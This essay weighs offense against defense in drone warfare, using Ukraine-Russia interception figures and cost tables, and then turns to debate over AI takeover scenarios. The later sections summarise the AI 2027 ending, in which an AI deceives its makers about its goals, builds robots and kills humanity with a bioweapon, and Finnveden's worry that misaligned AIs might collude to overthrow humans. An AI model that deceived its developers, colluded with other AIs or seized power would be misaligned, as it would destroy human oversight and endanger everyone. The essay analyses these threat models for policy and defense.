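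Drones help the defender because attackers have to leave cover to advance, and a camera overhead can then see them. A defender in a dugout is much harder to find. A small drone with an explosive charge costs about $500, so the defender can afford to send several after one vehicle. Both sides can also cover the whole front with drones. Ukraine's forces stopped more than 43,000 short-range drones in October 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). On a front of about 1,000 kilometers, that averages more than one per kilometer per day.

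Minefields, artillery and a shortage of soldiers also slow attackers down, and Russia uses drones to cut Ukrainian supply roads. The small gains are good evidence that drones have not made conquest easy, but weaker evidence that drones have made it harder.

### Why the same drones help the attacker far from the front

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with 117 small drones. Agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on trucks, and the drivers apparently didn't know what they were carrying. Near the bases, the cabin roofs opened and the drones flew out. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. The targets included long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds.

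These drones were much like the ones at the front, but their targets were in the open and the attackers were hidden. Russia also had to protect dozens of air bases, along with refineries, bridges and factories, while Ukraine could choose a few places to attack. The drones only had to destroy the aircraft, not hold the bases afterward.

Hangars with solid roofs would probably have stopped most of the drones, but Russia had neglected this kind of hardening. The attack would also be difficult to repeat. Ukraine took about a year and a half to prepare it, and, as with a zero-day exploit, using it alerted the defenders, so guards now know to look inside trucks.

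The attack cost Ukraine little compared with the damage it did, but it did not come close to deciding the war. Russia could lose ten bombers and keep fighting, and in 2026 it launched more drones and missiles at Ukrainian cities than ever.

### Cheap interceptors and faster drones

Russia's main long-range drone has been the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2. Each costs $20,000 to $50,000, while a missile for the American Patriot air defense system costs about $4 million, according to Delo.ua's *До 50 разів дешевше за "Шахед"*. A country that used Patriots against Shaheds would soon run out of money or missiles.

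Ukraine therefore built small drones that ram or blow up other drones. The cheapest cost $1,000 (Livingstone, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, 2026), and a well-known model, the Sting, costs $2,100 (DroneXL, 2026). Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no 'antidote' to Russia's new jet-powered drones* (2026) explains that radars, cameras and microphones that pick up engine noise track an incoming Shahed. An operator launches an interceptor toward it, and an onboard computer recognizes the target and steers the final approach, so the operator needs much less skill than before.

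Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of Russian drones in December 2025 and 90 percent in March 2026 (Kossov, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*, 2026). In May, Russia launched 2,500 drones in a single week, and Ukraine still shot them down at a high rate. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes this as the point where Ukraine gained the upper hand.

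Russia responded by building jet-powered drones. The Geran-2 flies at 150 to 180 kilometers an hour, but by July the newest jet models could reach 750, compared with about 300 for Ukraine's interceptors, according to *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors* (Aris, 2026). A jet drone can cross the area an interceptor covers before the interceptor climbs high enough to meet it. Russia launched about 180 jet drones in 2025 and more than 2,500 in August 2026 alone, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* reports.

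Ukraine's interception rate against jet drones has since recovered much of what it had lost. The September figures below come from President Zelensky. For October, the ministry counts 2,688 jet drones shot down, and *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* (Murdoch 2026) gives the interception rate for the main model. The other October numbers follow from these two figures if the rate was similar for all models. The November figures come from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych 2026).

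| Period in 2026 | Jet drones launched | Share shot down | Number not shot down |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 2,730 | 55% | 1,230 |
| October | about 4,500 | nearly 60% | about 1,800 |
| One week in late November | about 1,100 | 77% | 255 |

Ukraine stopped a larger share of Russia's drones in October than in September, but more got through because Russia launched many more. By late November the number getting through had fallen to a pace of about 1,100 a month, although Russia was launching even more than in October. On December 6 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said Ukraine was shooting down 80 percent of jet-powered drones and 95 to 100 percent of ordinary Shaheds (Fenbert 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). All these figures come from one side in the war, and outsiders can check only some of them.

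A high interception rate does not make a city safe. Fenbert reports that almost twice as many civilians died in October 2026 as in October 2025, partly because Ukraine stops few of Russia's ballistic missiles.

### The price of getting through

Russia's switch to jet-powered drones makes sense once you count the cost of the drones Ukraine destroys. Meduza says only that jet drones cost several times more than Shaheds, so the next table assumes $35,000 for a Shahed and four times that for a jet drone.

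| Type of drone | Share that Ukraine stops | Russia's cost for each one that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Shahed | 80% (December 2025) | $175,000 |
| Shahed | 90% (March 2026) | $350,000 |
| Shahed | 95% (December 2026) | $700,000 |
| Jet | 55% (September 2026) | $310,000 |
| Jet | 80% (December 2026) | $700,000 |

Interceptors doubled the real price of a Shahed attack in three months, and then doubled it again. In September a jet drone was better value despite its higher purchase price. At December's interception rates, the real price of the two was about the same, which may help explain why Russia still launches both. The Ukrainian adviser Serhii Beskrestnov estimated that ordinary Shaheds would no longer be worth launching once Ukraine stopped 70 to 80 percent of them (Euromaidan Press' *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (2026)). Russia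 has kept launching them past that point, perhaps because they also use up Ukraine's interceptors.

Ukraine's own costs vary even more, from $2,000 to $4 million per jet shot down, depending on the weapon (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save*). The jet in the table costs $140,000, so shooting one down can cost far less than the jet or nearly 30 times as much. F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jets Ukraine downs, using expensive missiles that are in short supply. Whether offense or defense has the advantage therefore depends on how fast Ukraine can replace those missiles with cheap interceptors quick enough to catch the jets.

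Zelensky said captured documents show that Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027 (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). If all of that went to jet drones at $140,000 each, Russia could launch about 235 a day, about 50% more than in late November.

### What the scaling model predicted

In 2019, when Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their conditions for offensive-then-defensive scaling to missiles and drone swarms, no military had used large armed swarms. They expected missiles to favor the attacker more and more as both sides built more of them. They started from a standard formula for missiles fired at a ship:

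Expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles and D the number of interceptors. P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and Q is the chance that a missile hits the ship if nothing stops it. Suppose P is 70 percent, every surviving missile hits, and the defender fires one interceptor at each missile. Ten missiles produce three hits on average, and a hundred produce thirty. The defender stops an average of 70 percent of the missiles in both cases, but a ship that survives three hits may not survive thirty.

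The defender could escape this pattern only by surrounding the ship with enough interceptors to block every path, which Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted was possible. They thought drones were more promising. A defensive drone can hover, coordinate with its neighbors and attack several targets in turn, so a large enough swarm might close off the air around what it is defending.

Ukraine's low interception rate against ballistic missiles mostly reflects a shortage of interceptors, so it is only weak support for the first expectation. From September to late November 2026, Ukraine intercepted 26 of an estimated 331 ballistic and hypersonic missiles, or about 8 percent, according to NV's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months*. Zelensky says Ukraine was receiving only 12 Patriot missiles a month. Russia was launching about 120 missiles a month, so even if every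 new Patriot had hit, Ukraine would have stopped only about 10 percent. We can infer little from this about what would happen if Ukraine had ten times as many interceptors and Russia had ten times as many missiles.

The drone figures are more informative. As both sides expanded their efforts that autumn, the number of jets getting through rose from September to October and then fell, as it would under offensive-then-defensive scaling. But three data points can't establish the pattern, and Ukraine was also improving its interceptors, while the model holds interceptor quality fixed.

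Changes in technology had a larger effect than changes in numbers. By spring, Ukraine was close to making ordinary Shaheds too expensive to use, but a new engine undid much of that progress within weeks.

Nobody has yet tested the defense that gave Garfinkel and Dafoe some hope for drone swarms, in which a coordinated cloud of drones hovers around a target such as a power station. Ukraine's interceptors chase individual drones instead. A poor country can still get some of the benefit by sending many cheap interceptors after each attacker. Suppose a $3,000 interceptor has only a 20 percent chance of catching a jet-powered drone. Ten would cost $30,000, and if their chances were independent, all ten would miss only about 11 percent of the time. That would be a good trade against a $140,000 drone if Ukraine had enough operators and radars to launch ten interceptors at once.

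### An AI that builds robots by the million

Ukraine and Russia are both limited by how many people and factories they have. An AI that could run factories without human workers would be much less limited by either. Defence Blog's *What Ukraine's drones really cost* gives an average price of about $12,000 for the Termit, a Ukrainian ground robot. A million of them would cost about $12 billion, which is what Russia reportedly plans to spend on drones in 2027. The Termit mostly carries supplies, and a robot that could fight or build houses would cost more at first.

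*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, describes how a misaligned AI might use such an industry. In one of its two endings, the United States has its most capable AI build robots as fast as possible to stay ahead of China. The AI has deceived its makers about its goals. Once there are enough robots to replace human workers, it kills everyone with a biological weapon and keeps building.

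Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (Vitalik Buterin, 2025) that this ending assumes the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about where they are now. Yet in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, Buterin reasons, the second-strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in people's buildings by then.

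Buterin estimates that better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects 12 to 18 people per case in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring that number down to about one or below. Tiny filters in the nose and lungs could also protect people, as could a wearable device that makes and injects medicine against a new infection.

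Buterin expects that such an attack would still harm people. But an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a good chance of partial failure might deter it. The argument depends on three conditions. Local authorities, rather than the leading AI, must control physical security in enough places. The leading AI must be unable to disable their defenses by hacking. And it must not control the news so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

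### Defensive acceleration

This reply is based on defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a policy Buterin proposed in 2023. Developers would speed up technologies that make people harder to attack, such as air purification, secure software and tools for spotting manipulation, so that they arrive before the weapons they protect against. Buterin prefers defenses that work without a central authority, because whoever controls a central system could turn it against the people it protects.

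Buterin's aim is to "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less, which means relying more on hardening and less on surveillance and preemption. On this view, a leader also should not try to stay far ahead of everyone, because if one AI is much stronger than the rest and turns out to be misaligned, nobody can build countermeasures in time. Buterin therefore wants the technology to spread, although he also favors slowing superintelligent AI through a treaty on the most advanced hardware.

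Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that defenses would arrive first without a deliberate effort. In a comment on Buterin's essay, he asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. His concern is fair, since companies had little incentive to build one before the harm occurred. Defensive acceleration is meant to provide that incentive through public money or donations, but someone still has to guess which harms are coming.

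### Surviving the first strike without winning the war

Kokotajlo answered Buterin the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He accepts that good preparation could prevent a sudden, complete victory, and says real events would probably be messier than the scenario. But he points out that France, for example, would need a power grid that resists hacking and would also have to beat an army of robots and drones from American and Chinese factories, which the misaligned AI controls by then.

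The American and Chinese economies together are about fifteen times the size of France's. Under the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's forces, France would lose badly even though the technology favored defense. Unlike filters and lamps, France's nuclear weapons might deter an AI that valued its factories.

Kokotajlo also doubts that a friendly second-strongest AI would exist. He thinks the leading companies would probably have merged with their rivals or driven them out of business, and the remaining AIs might also be misaligned because every company had been racing. The leading AI could fund many impressive defensive projects while quietly neglecting the few that would stop it. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that human experts could list promising defenses themselves, and that an AI which kept missing good ideas would look suspicious. This would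 work only if the company's managers were already worried enough to check.

Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders to overcome. Davidson thought six months would matter little, because physical infrastructure takes years to build. They may both be right about different speeds of growth. If the leader and the follower start with equal industries, and the follower begins building robots six months later, the size of the leader's advantage depends on how fast those industries grow.

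| Time for the number of robots to double | Leader's robots for each of the follower's | Result if an attacker needs three to one |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 | the follower holds out |
| 6 months | 2 | the follower holds out |
| 3 months | 4 | the follower loses |
| 1 month | 64 | the follower loses |

The result changes at a robot doubling time of about four months. Human-run industry grows far more slowly, so the first robot factories would probably not give the leader a decisive advantage, though factories built and run by robots might. The table also applies to a misaligned follower, which could make up a six-month delay and then win if its robots doubled faster than the leader's.

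Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who joined the discussion, suggested having different companies' AIs run different parts of a country's armed forces, so that no single AI controlled them all. But Finnveden worried that all the AIs might be misaligned and agree to overthrow humans and divide the gains. Davidson replied that one AI could do better by informing on the others in exchange for a reward. Finnveden doubted that humans would credibly offer a large enough reward. A government could prepare by deciding in advance what it would offer and who had the authority to promise it.

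### Who has more factories

Technology can favor the attacker while resources favor the defender. A leader with ten times a follower's industry is safe for now even if an attacker needs only half the defender's resources to win, unless a single successful attack would be fatal.

Suppose the follower's industry doubles every year, perhaps because it hands more of its economy to AI, while the leader's grows by 10 percent a year. If both put the same share of their industry into the conflict, the follower will eventually be able to win whatever the offense-defense balance is, as long as that balance stays fixed.

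| Resources an attacker needs, compared with the defender | Years until the follower can win |
|---|---|
| half as much | 2.7 |
| the same | 3.9 |
| three times as much | 5.7 |
| ten times as much | 7.7 |

Moving from the first row to the third would strengthen defense much more than trenches and machine guns did in most battles, and it would give the leader three more years. Matching the follower's growth would protect the leader indefinitely, so the leader should worry at least as much about growth as about weapons, even if everything it knows about war favors the defender.

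Neither table implies that the leader should attack. The leader could speed up its own industry, though rushing might mean trusting an AI it had not checked properly. It could also negotiate limits on robots or chips. Kokotajlo prefers international control of advanced AI development, which he thinks could work even if offense generally beats defense.

A limit on robots would be easier to check than a limit on software, because large factories need land, metal and electricity, and are visible in satellite images. Counting robot soldiers would be harder, because a software update could turn a robot that stacks shelves or drives a truck into part of an army. Governments would therefore have to know who can update civilian robots, as well as how many military robots there are.
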